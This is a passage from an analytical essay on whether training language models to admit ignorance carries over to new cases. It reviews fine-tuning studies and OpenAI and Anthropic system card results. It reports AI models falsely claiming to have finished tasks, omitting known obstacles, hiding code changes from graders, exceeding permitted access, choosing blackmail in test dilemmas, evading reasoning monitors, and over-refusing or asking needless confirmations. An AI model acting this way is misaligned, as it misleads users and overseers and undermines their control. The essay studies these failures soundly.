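A company may fine-tune a model to teach it the company's contracts or this month's news. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *SEAT*, a revised version of *Don’t Make It Up*, that this can stop a model from admitting ignorance about unrelated things. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one of three sets of new facts: invented contracts, invented authors, or news from the first half of 2025.

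Kevin Farrell announced Pope Francis's death on April 21, 2025. Before fine-tuning, Llama said it had no information when asked whose death Farrell announced that day. After fine-tuning on the invented contracts, it answered, "The death of a 14-year-old boy," and when the fine-tuning used LoRA, it answered, "Ringo Starr's."

The main test has 187 questions about things that don't exist, such as the lifespan of a mythical creature from "RYFUNOP." Human judges counted a response as an abstention only if it clearly admitted ignorance and referred to the question. The table gives the range across the three sets of new facts. The models learned the new facts almost perfectly with every method.

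| Fine-tuning method | Abstention, Llama3-8B | Abstention, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all weights | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA | 0–13% | 5–15% |
| R-Tuning | 0–2% | 5–19% |
| New facts mixed with examples of abstention | 49–81% | 64–78% |
| SEAT | 95–98% | 99–100% |

R-Tuning's poor result may come partly from the scoring, which probably would not count an invented answer followed by "I am unsure" as abstention. But ordinary fine-tuning removed abstention completely, and a simple search for common phrases of ignorance also put its abstention rate at 0%.

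Shen and colleagues attribute the loss to drift in the model's internal activations. In the original Llama, activations for familiar facts were clearly separate from those for invented ones. After the model learned the contracts, its activations for invented authors, which it had never studied, overlapped with those for familiar facts. They also prove a limit on how much abstention can change:

change in abstention ≤ constant × average change in final activations

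The average is over questions the model should decline, so a large loss of abstention requires the final activations to move a lot on those questions. That requirement is nearly unavoidable because the model computes its output from those activations, so the inequality doesn't show that drift is the underlying cause.

A simpler possible cause is that the model learns to answer questions about unfamiliar names, because every training example pairs such a question with a confident answer. Zhang and colleagues gave much the same diagnosis of ordinary fine-tuning when they introduced R-Tuning.

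SEAT changes the training in two ways. It freezes a random 80% or so of the weights, which limits drift. It also copies each training example with the main name replaced by a random one, and penalizes the model for departing from the original model's predictions on the copy:

loss = loss on new facts + *γ* × KL(original model ‖ trained model, on renamed examples)

*γ* is 1 in the experiments. For example, when the model is learning the address in one company's contract, the second term discourages it from inventing an address for a company that wasn't in its training data.

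When Llama was trained on the contracts, freezing weights alone preserved abstention on 81% of the test questions, using the renamed examples alone preserved it on 63%, and doing both preserved it on 95%. The result for freezing alone is good evidence that drift matters, because the training examples were unchanged. But freezing was less reliable for close questions than for distant ones. The model with frozen weights still made up a delivery address in Brussels when asked about a contract it had not seen.

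Shen and colleagues stress that SEAT needs no alignment data, meaning examples written to teach good behaviour. But the original model serves a similar purpose, because it already declines questions about invented names and the penalty trains the new model to copy it, much as Li and Gu's student copied a prompted teacher. The main test also uses invented names, so it is close to what the penalty covers. Models trained on contracts still abstained on 91–96% of questions about the invented authors, and vice versa, but the kind of ignorance was the same in both cases. None of the tests included questions with missing or false premises.

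SEAT doesn't seem to cause much over-refusal. The models correctly answered about 99% of questions about well-known facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. Those questions are easy, but Llama's score on the harder TriviaQA also rose, from 51% to 58%.

### Whether a removable disposition can be general

How broadly a model admits ignorance and how well that behaviour survives later training are separate properties, and a model can have one without the other. Llama declined questions about recent news, invented companies and mythical creatures before it was trained on 400 questions about contracts. Losing the behaviour after that training does not change how broad it was, so the loss does not show that it was only a surface habit.

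The patchwork hypothesis predicts that training on contracts would mainly damage abstention on questions about contracts, and that training on mathematics would not affect abstention on factual questions. In both cases the loss spread much further, which suggests that abstention on different subjects depends on something shared, such as a common threshold. This doesn't show that the model used that threshold well, because a general readiness to decline questions would disappear in the same way.

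The loss of a behaviour also need not mean the loss of the knowledge behind it. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a related form of honesty. They gave a 3B model a set of facts and rules and asked whether a conclusion followed. If it didn't, the model could say so and list everything that did follow, which earned *r* points if a program accepted the list. It could also bluff that the conclusion followed, which always earned *b* points. If the program accepts a share *p* of the model's lists, honesty should survive when

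*pr* / *b* > 1

Below that threshold, models usually learned to answer confidently instead of admitting ignorance. In one set of runs where honesty fell sharply, a probe fitted before the training could still recover the right answer from the model's activations.

The order of training mattered too. A model trained at a ratio of 0.92 from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honesty and recovered to at most 47%. When the researchers first trained the same model with a higher reward for honesty and then cut the reward to the same level, it stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs.

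It looks as if the disposition had become durable, but the incentives had also changed. The generous phase raised the share of accepted lists from 66% to 77%, which moves the ratio from 0.92 to about 1.07, so by then honesty was rewarded more than dishonesty. However, Bottman and Oblomkov found one model that stayed 83% honest after the ratio was cut to 0.93, so an established habit may survive a slightly unfavourable reward.

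Ordinary reinforcement learning does not encourage a model to admit ignorance, because it gives that response the same reward as a wrong answer. A developer who wants to preserve the behavior probably has to keep rewarding it, for example by including unanswerable problems in later training, as Shi and colleagues did. Anyone who claims that a model admits what it does not know should also say which version was tested, and a company that fine-tunes the model on its own records would need to test it again.

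## Commercial models faced with missing tools, missing files and impossible tasks

Most of the models in these experiments were small and open, so researchers could retrain them and examine their internals. OpenAI and Anthropic train much larger models and sell them as agents that can take on whole jobs, where missing files and broken tools are common. Both companies report how their models handle these problems in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. Outsiders can't repeat the training and usually know little about what it contained, but OpenAI's account of GPT-5 describes the situations in which the model learned to admit that it could not do a task.

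### Rewarding GPT-5 for admitting that a task is impossible

OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, sometimes claimed to have finished tasks it hadn't. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) suggests that reinforcement learning can encourage this. If a grader is easy to fool, a model can earn a high reward by claiming success even when its own reasoning shows doubt.

OpenAI tried to correct this incentive in gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. It gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. The tasks came from three settings in which earlier models had been especially deceptive:

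- coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as no network access, missing hardware or a job far too large for it
- questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes
- requests from which OpenAI had removed something essential, such as the image the user was asking about

OpenAI then compared gpt-5-thinking with o3 on four tests. The first three rows of the table show the share of responses that OpenAI did not classify as deceptive, and the last row shows abstention recall. The final column gives the change on the bell-curve scale used for *d′*, because a ten-point gain is harder to achieve near 100% than near 50%. A uniform shift towards admitting failure would produce roughly the same change in every row of that column.

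| Test | Closest training setting | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Change on the bell-curve scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about charts, with the image removed | Missing input | 13% | 91% | 2.5 |
| Web research with broken tools | Broken tools | 39% | 89% | 1.5 |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | Coding | 53% | 83% | 0.9 |
| *AbstentionBench* | Missing input, for some questions | 44% | 53% | 0.2 |

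The largest change is more than ten times the smallest, so a uniform shift in behavior explains the results poorly. The biggest gain is on the image test, which is nearly a copy of one of the training settings. The first three tests probably all belong on the lowest rung of the ladder of distance, with new tasks but familiar obstacles. OpenAI also divided the coding tasks by type of obstacle and found less deception than in o3 for 10 of the 11 types. That would be stronger evidence of generalization if some of the 11 types had been absent from training, but the card does not identify any that were.

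Of the four, only *AbstentionBench* goes well beyond the training settings, and even its whole gain could come from overlap with them. Twelve of its 30 question sets have underspecified context, as do the training requests with important content removed. If OpenAI averaged over the sets as Kirichenko and colleagues did, a gain of about 22 points on those 12 would raise the overall average by nine points, even with no change on the other 18, which include false premises and unknown futures.

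The final figure of 53% is also unimpressive, since it falls in the lower half of the range Kirichenko and colleagues found for older and often much smaller models. This comparison is rough because OpenAI may have used a different prompt or judge. Even so, gpt-5-thinking was clearly far better at reporting a missing image than at abstaining in general.

All these figures compare o3 with gpt-5-thinking, a newer model that differs in many ways besides its training on infeasible tasks, including separate training to reduce factual errors. The infeasible tasks very likely caused much of the three large gains, because those gains are so big and the behavior measured is so close to what OpenAI rewarded. The nine-point change on *AbstentionBench* could have come from almost any difference between the two models.

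### Obscure facts and answerable questions

None of the three training settings involves a knowledge gap. OpenAI tested knowledge gaps separately with SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, and did not let the models search the web. It reports each model's accuracy and "hallucination rate". For o3 the two add up to 100%, so the hallucination rate appears to be the share of all questions answered wrongly. If so, the model must have declined the remaining questions, and the last two columns below are calculated on that basis.

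| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Declined, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 11% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 67% |

The model that had learned to report missing images and broken browsers still answered 40% of these questions wrong and declined only 5%. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini declined more than half. Per hundred questions, it gave 49 fewer wrong answers than its predecessor, o4-mini, and only two fewer correct ones. If the two small models could answer about the same number of questions correctly, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined roughly one in twelve of those it could have answered, and its *d′* was about 1.8.

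OpenAI describes the infeasible-task training only for gpt-5-thinking. If the smaller model had it too, the two models still behaved very differently on knowledge gaps despite the same training. If only the larger model had it, very little carried over to knowledge gaps. In both cases, whether a model admits that it can't see an image is a poor predictor of whether it will admit that it doesn't know a date.

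The published tests also provide little evidence about false abstention. The chart test removed every image, so a model that always claimed it couldn't see the image would have scored perfectly. Every coding task contained an obstacle, so the results don't show whether gpt-5-thinking gives up too soon on work that is hard but possible. The same problem arises with tools, because an error code may mean that a website is down for good or that the agent should try again in a few seconds. An agent that had learned to stop at the first error would look honest in the test but frustrate users by abandoning tasks that it might have completed by retrying.

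The closest OpenAI comes to testing answerable questions is BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Some are ambiguous and have no correct answer, while others come with text that settles the answer. gpt-5-thinking scored about the same as o3 on the ambiguous questions and slightly lower on the settled ones. It may have become a little too ready to say "can't tell", although that would normally also raise its score somewhat on the ambiguous questions. It may instead have picked the wrong person more often.

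### Deception in real conversations

OpenAI also ran an automated monitor over a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying, and checked whether the reply misrepresented that reasoning or what the model had done. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking.

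This is in some ways better evidence than the four tests, because ordinary users did not choose their requests to resemble OpenAI's training tasks. But the monitor covers many kinds of deception, some minor, and OpenAI's text does not include separate percentages for failing to admit that a task was impossible. The only category where gpt-5-thinking did worse was leaving out citations despite an instruction to include them, often when it had no relevant sources to cite.

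The absolute rates are also uncertain. On an internal dataset, OpenAI estimated that 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and that it caught 84% of deceptive conversations. If half of that dataset was deceptive, the monitor would have flagged about 20% of the honest conversations in it, yet it flagged only 2.1% of all gpt-5-thinking's real conversations. So either much less than half of the dataset was deceptive or its honest conversations were harder to judge than normal ones, and the 81% may not apply to ordinary use. The comparison between the models should be more reliable, since the same monitor was used for both.

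A model could also look more honest to such a monitor just by revealing less in its reasoning. Later measurements, which OpenAI added to the card in April 2026, make this less likely here, because gpt-5-thinking's reasoning was easier to monitor than o3's on average across the test environments.

### OpenAI's models up to November 2026

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI repeated its tests of the deceptive behaviors discussed in the GPT-5 card and added tests for two more that it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. One of these, "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", sounds like an agent's version of false abstention, where the model stops to ask about something when it could have gone ahead. This test is useful because a reward for admitting obstacles could easily produce an agent that asks too often.

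The settings used to train GPT-5 also appear in the names of later tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests called "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool", and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes "Blocker Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". These situations are sensible to test because agents often face them. But if OpenAI still trains on similar tasks, good results would mainly show that the training worked on the kinds of tasks it covered.

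An agent that doesn't admit it can't do a task within its limits may break those limits. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it described a test for this, based on what it had learned from an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gave models hard or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the targets they were allowed to access. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

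That is a very large improvement in the model's actions, but the score doesn't measure what Astra told the user. An agent that stayed within its limits, failed, and then described the task as finished would also score zero.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that both new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's summary that the models were more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work."

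The word "known" suggests that the models had detected the obstacle and left it out of their reports, much as Qwen3-4B noticed that a problem lacked information and answered anyway. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Instructions can't supply a missing file, so they must have worked mainly by getting the models to report obstacles they had already found, or to check for them more carefully.

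By Liu and colleagues' standard for agents, these models got better at avoiding the wrong action but worse at reporting that something had stopped them. A user who isn't told about a missing file may rely on incomplete work.

A missing file is close to the missing inputs on which OpenAI had trained GPT-5 more than a year earlier, so the regression happened on a kind of case that should have been familiar. This counts against the assumption that the behavior, once trained, will carry over to a company's later models. It tells us less about generalization, because we don't know how much of the original training OpenAI repeated. Later training on tasks that can always be completed might have eroded the behavior, as it did in the small models of Shi and colleagues. A simpler possibility is that the new models leave out caveats about missing files to keep their reports short, since OpenAI advertises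 that they get better results with fewer output tokens.

Mowshowitz is more pessimistic about the results overall. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges to get harder, so he takes similar scores as a sign of falling behind. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. That evasion is a problem for repeating the measurement OpenAI made on GPT-5's conversations. But awareness of being tested does not easily explain the omissions, since a model trying to look good would presumably have mentioned the missing file.

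### Missing tools and false premises in Claude

Anthropic tests several kinds of ignorance separately, which makes it possible to ask whether they improve together. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, distinguishes factual hallucinations, in which the model makes up facts about the world, from input hallucinations, in which it makes up something about its own situation. The tests of input hallucination consist of two sets of 500 prompts:

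- In the missing-tool set, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but no tool for doing so is connected.
- In the missing-context set, a template has an unfilled placeholder, an attachment is absent or the user refers to an earlier conversation that never took place.

When asked to use a tool they lacked, earlier Claude models often made up a tool call and its results. Mythos Preview consistently replied that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run. This response is better than a bare refusal and would be hard to produce by training a model on one stock phrase.

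Anthropic shows the rates in charts, and *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card, gives the figures. Mythos Preview avoided making things up on 84.8% of the missing-tool prompts, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for the older Opus 4.5. It scored 93.8% on missing context. On questions with false premises, however, it scored 80.0%, only four points above Opus 4.6's 76.0%.

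Higher is almost certainly better for the last pair of numbers, even though Anthropic calls them dishonesty rates in the chart's caption. If the caption were right, Mythos Preview would be the worst model, but Anthropic writes in the accompanying text that it was the most consistent model and the most likely to push back on false premises.

These gains look very uneven at first. On the bell-curve scale, the missing-tool score rose by about 1.7 and the false-premise score by about 0.1. If Anthropic had raised the model's willingness to admit every kind of problem by about 1.7, its false-premise score would have gone from 76% to about 99%.

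But the way Anthropic chose the two sets of questions widens the gap between the results. It selected missing-tool prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate, and it acknowledges that this makes Opus 4.6 look worse. Almost any other model would do better on prompts selected this way. Anthropic also made the false-premise test substantially harder, because the version used for Opus 4.6 was no longer difficult enough to distinguish good models from better ones.

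The comparison with Opus 4.5 avoids part of this problem, because Anthropic did not choose the prompts based on that model's failures, and the gap is still about 50 points. Some bias remains, because the two Opus models are closely related and probably fail on many of the same prompts. Mythos Preview probably did improve a lot on missing tools, but 59 points is not a reliable estimate of the improvement.

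The false-premise test also measures only whether a model acts on what it can already recognize. Anthropic asks about an invented concept or nonexistent study in two ways, once directly ("Does X exist?") and once in a question that takes X for granted ("How is X typically applied?"). It counts the model as dishonest if it correctly rejects X in the first case but answers as if X were real in the second. A model that mistook X for something real would accept it both times and would not count as dishonest. Missing tools are different, because the model only has to check what is connected.

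Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.5% on missing tools, 91.8% on missing context and 77.2% on false premises. It beat Mythos Preview on the first and trailed it on the other two. If one general tendency to admit ignorance determined all three scores, we would expect the same model to lead on all three. But the gaps are small, and with 500 prompts in a set, the two-point gap on missing context could easily be chance.

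### Obscure facts in Claude

Anthropic tests knowledge gaps with obscure questions that the model has to answer from memory. A model's score is its number of correct answers minus its number of wrong ones, and declining to answer doesn't change it. Mythos Preview had the highest scores, which Anthropic interprets as "better calibration than previous models."

A model can raise this score without admitting ignorance. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that on one of the sets, SimpleQA Verified, Opus 4.6 answered about 46% of questions correctly and Mythos Preview answered 70.2% correctly. Two models with those accuracies that never declined a question would score 46 − 54, or −8, and 70.2 − 29.8, or about 40. So knowing more facts could raise the score by about 48 points with no change in abstention. To measure abstention, we would need to know how often each model declined the questions it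 could not answer.

Anthropic (2026) reports in a Transparency Hub summary that Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more correct answers than Sonnet 5 on a test of factual questions across 41 subjects, but also slightly more wrong ones. Every response counted as right, wrong or declined, so Sonnet 5.5 must have declined less often. Its overall score was still higher than Sonnet 5's, but lower than those of the other Claude models in the comparison.

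This was a partial reversal, since Anthropic had described hallucination in Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. It may still have been a reasonable tradeoff, because a model that can answer more questions correctly should decline fewer. We can't tell without knowing how many of the extra answers were to questions that Sonnet 5 had correctly declined.

### Reporting what an agent did

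Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another model look for eight kinds of misleading behavior, including false claims that a task was finished. Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of them. The two were similar on the eighth, which was dodging sensitive political or social questions or answering them too cautiously.

Anthropic also tested whether models would volunteer unflattering information. During some training exercises, Claude had hidden code changes from the automated system that graded it. Researchers later gave models the records of those sessions and asked only for a summary of the work. In 96.2% of its summaries, Sonnet 5.5 disclosed what Claude had hidden. The larger Opus 5.5 did about equally well, and the other Claude models in the comparison did worse.

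That looks much better than the omissions in GPT-6.2, but the tasks differ. Summarizing a completed record that contains the hidden change is probably easier than remembering to mention a missing file at the end of a long job. We also have no common test for comparing the two companies' models.

On MASK, a public test of whether a model under pressure will state something it believes is false, Sonnet 5.5 did so less often than Opus 5.5 but more often than Sonnet 5. Anthropic similarly found that Opus 4.6 gave in to pressure slightly more often than Opus 4.5. MASK tests honesty about things a model believes, not abstention, but these results are further evidence that a developer can improve one form of honesty while another gets worse.

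Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files and earlier messages significantly less than previous models did, and made fewer false claims to have completed tasks. On other measures of misleading the user, it was broadly similar to recent models. Its handling of missing or misread inputs again improved more than its honesty in general, this time in an audit that did not depend on a list of Opus 4.6's failures.

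### Why uneven gains do not settle the matter

One easy explanation for these results, in line with the patchwork hypothesis, is that Anthropic noticed its models inventing the results of tools they did not have and trained them on similar cases, which largely fixed that problem but did little for false premises. Anthropic probably did try to fix the invented tool results, since it had collected hundreds of them from Opus 4.6 and calls reducing hallucinations a core aim of training.

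A general disposition to admit ignorance could still produce uneven scores if some kinds of ignorance are harder to detect than others. A model can easily verify that a tool is missing because its prompt lists the connected tools. For a made-up scientific theory, it has to judge from memory whether something unfamiliar is invented or merely obscure. Training that made a model equally willing to admit every problem it noticed would therefore help most with problems that are easy to notice. Anthropic's false-premise test partly controls for this by also asking the direct question, so detection is unlikely to fully explain the uneven scores there. The indirect version may still be harder, since the model has to question the premise while working out how to answer.

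Improved general ability is another possible explanation. Mythos Preview can correctly answer many more questions about obscure facts than Opus 4.6, and it may also use information from long prompts more reliably. Either improvement could reduce some kinds of hallucination without training the model to abstain.

To choose between these explanations, we need to know what the models trained on. Anthropic describes the data only in general terms, as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, synthetic data from other models and, in some cases, user data. If the data included prompts with missing tools, the 84.8% shows that Mythos Preview handles new examples of a familiar problem. Otherwise, it would be some of the best evidence so far that admitting ignorance can carry over to a new setting.

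OpenAI's GPT-5 system card is more informative on this point. Its results are closer to what we would expect if training had taught the model to admit ignorance case by case, though there may also be a small general improvement.

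## How varied the training and the tests need to be

OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking to admit failure in three settings, and the model improved most on tests that resembled them. Developers can't train on everything users might ask for, so they need to know how much variety is enough.

How varied the training examples need to be depends on what the training does. If each kind of ignorance needs its own examples, developers have to collect many of every kind. If the model already recognizes most unanswerable questions, a few examples might be enough to make it act on that recognition. One proposal is to train the model on the reasons for being honest, in the hope that it will apply them to new cases.

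### Many examples or a few

Covering every kind of ignorance is the cautious choice, because models represent different kinds with signals that only partly overlap, and Tülu 3 improved on most kinds but not on the one its examples seem to have left out. But nobody has a complete list of kinds, and adding more "I don't know" examples tends to make a model decline more questions it could answer. Wen and colleagues report a similar tradeoff for safety refusals, where a small number of safety examples reduced harmful responses without hurting general ability, but too many made models overly defensive.

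The payphone experiment is the best evidence that a few examples can be enough, at least for missing premises. Li and Gu also examined why training on one problem could work about as well as training on hundreds. In a typical weight matrix of Qwen3-4B, about two-thirds of the payphone gradient's squared size lay along a single direction, and the gradient from unseen unanswerable problems was similarly concentrated. If most missing-premise problems push the weights in roughly the same direction, training on hundreds more would add little after the first.

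However, payphone training and training on 1,120 mixed problems changed the weights in mostly different ways, although they produced fairly similar scores. The cosine similarity between the two total weight changes was only 0.16 to 0.22, depending on model size. The resulting models could therefore behave quite differently on false premises or missing tools, which the test did not include.

### Training on the reasons

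In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how far several kinds of ethical training carried over to new situations. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often the model took the unethical option, averaged over the three tests.

| Extra training | Amount of data (tokens) | Unethical choices |
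|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on examples of the right action helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the test. Training on responses that also explained the choice worked much better. The advice data was less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Yet it worked as well as 28 times as much data on dilemmas similar to those in the test. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misbehavior.

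It's less clear that the explanations themselves made the difference. The researchers gave Claude extra instructions to get responses with more ethical reasoning, but the most effective set also told it to be transparent and to let humans make the final decisions. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it.

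Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, they varied the reinforcement learning tasks by adding more complex background instructions and descriptions of tools the tasks didn't require. The model improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas, even though the users' requests stayed the same. For abstention, this suggests that developers could add variety with little effort by placing the same unanswerable question in many different contexts.

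None of these experiments tested abstention directly. The closest test checked whether models made up facts about the constitution, and models trained on documents did better than models trained on the same material as questions and answers. The researchers suspect that question-and-answer training can teach a model that the assistant invents things when asked about a topic.

The advice data does include some abstention. In the one example that Kutasov and colleagues published, the person in charge of a power grid's cybersecurity asks how much of the network automated defenses should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to give a number, partly because it doesn't know enough about the grid, and suggests ways to think about the decision. But Claude's instructions for writing varied prompts were to avoid claiming that a model had information or abilities it lacked, because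 the model usually responded by pointing out the false claim. Those instructions would tend to remove examples in which a tool or file is missing.

Seven months later, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This remark is not specifically about abstention either. It is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training transferred badly, but it is a reason not to assume that their better methods solved the problem.

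Resisting blackmail also differs from admitting ignorance. A model that reads a compromising email can easily detect that blackmail is possible, so the main difficulty is choosing what to do. Training on reasons might similarly help a model that has detected a missing price and is about to invent one. It would do little for a model that has high confidence that Christoph Schlingensief was a painter, because that model detects no conflict between honesty and its answer.

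### Two training sources instead of one

The most direct evidence on variety comes from an appendix to *You Only Pass Once*, by Luo, He and colleagues (2026). They trained a small network to edit Qwen2.5-7B's activations as the model ran, without changing the model's weights. They call this network a probe, although it changes the activations rather than just reading them. It learned to pick one of two possible answers or "cannot answer."

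The training data came from two sources: MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, and αNLI, which gives two observations and asks which of two explanations fits them better. To make an αNLI question unanswerable, the researchers replaced both observations with unrelated text. They then tested the model on HellaSwag, which was not in the training data, using 375 answerable and 125 unanswerable questions.

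After training on 2,000 MuSiQue examples, the model wrongly abstained on 101 of the answerable HellaSwag questions (26.9%). Replacing half of the training examples with αNLI examples reduced this to 37 (9.9%). The total number of correct responses, counting both answers and abstentions, rose by only 31, so the model must have answered more of the answerable questions wrongly or failed to abstain on more of the unanswerable ones.

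The next table shows the share of all HellaSwag questions that each version handled correctly. For the last column, Luo and colleagues reset the threshold so that the model abstained on the quarter of questions it scored as least answerable, which matches the actual share of unanswerable questions.

| Training | With the model's own threshold | With the threshold reset |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 68.2% | 74.4% |
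| αNLI | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| Half MuSiQue, half αNLI | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| None, with a prompt offering "cannot answer" | 70.2% | 78.4% |

Resetting the threshold of the model trained on MuSiQue alone improved its score exactly as much as adding the second source did. The second source therefore seems to have taught the model how readily to abstain, but not how to recognize unanswerable questions better. That is still useful, because developers usually don't know what share of users' questions are unanswerable and so can't reset the threshold this way. However, the untrained model scored highest once its threshold was set correctly.

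Some of the benefit may have come from similarity between the training data and the test, rather than from variety. αNLI is much more like HellaSwag than MuSiQue is, since αNLI and HellaSwag both ask a model to use common sense to choose between two short pieces of text. Training on αNLI alone gave more than two-thirds of the improvement. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to add a second source that was no more similar to the test than the first.

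The need for variety may also depend on model size. A 1.5B model trained only on αNLI abstained on just 8% of the unanswerable HellaSwag questions, while one trained only on MuSiQue wrongly abstained on 70% of the answerable ones. Training a small model on a single source can therefore make it abstain far too rarely or far too often on new material, depending on the source.

A larger model can also depend heavily on its training source. Luo and colleagues used LoRA to train the 7B model to judge whether a passage contained enough information to answer a question. With 2,000 training examples from one dataset, it was right 91% of the time on new questions from that dataset but only 69% of the time on three others. Without this training, the model was right 71% of the time. A method that used a fixed direction in the model's activations lost only about two points on new datasets, from 82.5%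 to 80.2%, though its threshold relied on exactly half of the questions being unanswerable.

All of these datasets involve missing information, so the experiments vary the source and subject but not the kind of ignorance. The *Abstain-R1* experiments come a little closer to testing the effect of that variety. The version trained only on mathematics was slightly better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions than the finished model, which was trained on several kinds of ignorance, but the two also differed in the amount and type of training.

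### Leaving out one kind at a time

A better experiment would keep the amount of training fixed and omit one kind of ignorance at a time. Researchers would train eight copies of a model, each on seven of the eight kinds in the table at the start, and test each copy on the kind left out of its training.

Every test question would need a similar one that the model can answer. For a false premise, this could be "When did Mark Twain write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*?" For an unknown future, it could be "Which country hosted the 2012 Olympics?", and for a missing tool, it could be the same request with the tool connected. Knowledge gaps are harder to match because rewording a question won't supply the missing fact. The researchers would have to pair the question about Schlingensief with a question the model can answer about an equally obscure director. They should also report separately on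 wrong answers that the model gives every time, since these seem to be the hardest to catch.

Training would have to leave out overlapping kinds of question together, such as outdated facts and unknown futures, or the two kinds of underspecified question. The omitted questions should also come from datasets not used in training, or the model might recognize their style.

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for the omitted kind. The figures are invented and assume that before training the model abstains on 40% of the unanswerable questions and 5% of their twins, which gives a *d′* of 1.4.

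| Hypothesis | Recall | False-abstention rate | *d′* | As an agent | After later training on solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General disposition | 80% | 6% | 2.4 | Stops when a task is impossible and finishes its twin | Any loss affects all kinds |
| Patchwork | 42% | 5% | 1.4 | Acts much as before | Loss is greatest on kinds close to the new training |
| Blanket shift | 80% | 29% | 1.4 | Also stops on many tasks it could finish | Recall and false abstentions fall together |

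The general disposition and the blanket shift predict the same recall, so we need the answerable twins to distinguish them. The twins are most useful for kinds where the model starts with a modest *d′*. If *d′* for those kinds rises after training on other kinds, the model must have learned more than a lower threshold for admitting ignorance.

The experiment should also compare the trained model with two others. The first is the original model with a prompt telling it to abstain when a question has no answer. If the prompt works as well as the training, the training has removed the need for the prompt but hasn't given the model a broader ability. The second is a copy trained on all eight kinds, which would show how much leaving some out lowered performance. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with one, two and four kinds in training, using the same total number of examples, to measure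 how much each additional kind helps.

About 500 pairs of each kind would be enough to estimate a false-abstention rate near 5% to within two percentage points and a *d′* near 2.5 to within about 0.2. The researchers should also train several copies for each omitted kind, since results can differ between training runs.

The last two columns require further tests. In the agent test, researchers should try the trained kinds first and then the omitted one, so they can tell whether a failure comes from the new setting or the new kind. They should then fine-tune the models on solvable problems and on new facts and repeat all the tests, because such fine-tuning stopped some of the earlier models from abstaining.

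### How many kinds a test should cover

Suppose a model passes on all eight omitted kinds. That would be impressive, but it would not show that the model admits ignorance of every kind. If a share *f* of all kinds would defeat the model, the chance that eight randomly chosen kinds all miss the problem is

(1 − *f*)⁸

A model that fails on 31% of all kinds (*f* = 0.31) has a 5% chance of passing on all eight tested. By the usual statistical standard, eight successes are therefore compatible with failure on nearly a third of all kinds. The model would have to pass on 29 out of 29 kinds to bring that limit down to 10%.

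The calculation is generous because researchers choose kinds they have thought of, which developers have usually thought of too, rather than a random sample. It also depends on how finely someone divides the kinds, since splitting missing tools into 29 varieties wouldn't make the evidence any broader.

Most companies only need to know whether a model admits ignorance in the kinds of cases they use it for. A law firm that uses a model to answer questions about contracts mainly needs to know whether it admits ignorance when a clause is missing, a contract is out of date or a file won't open. Good results on those cases would justify relying on the model for them, even if nobody knew how it handled questions about the future.

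### What the error rates mean in use

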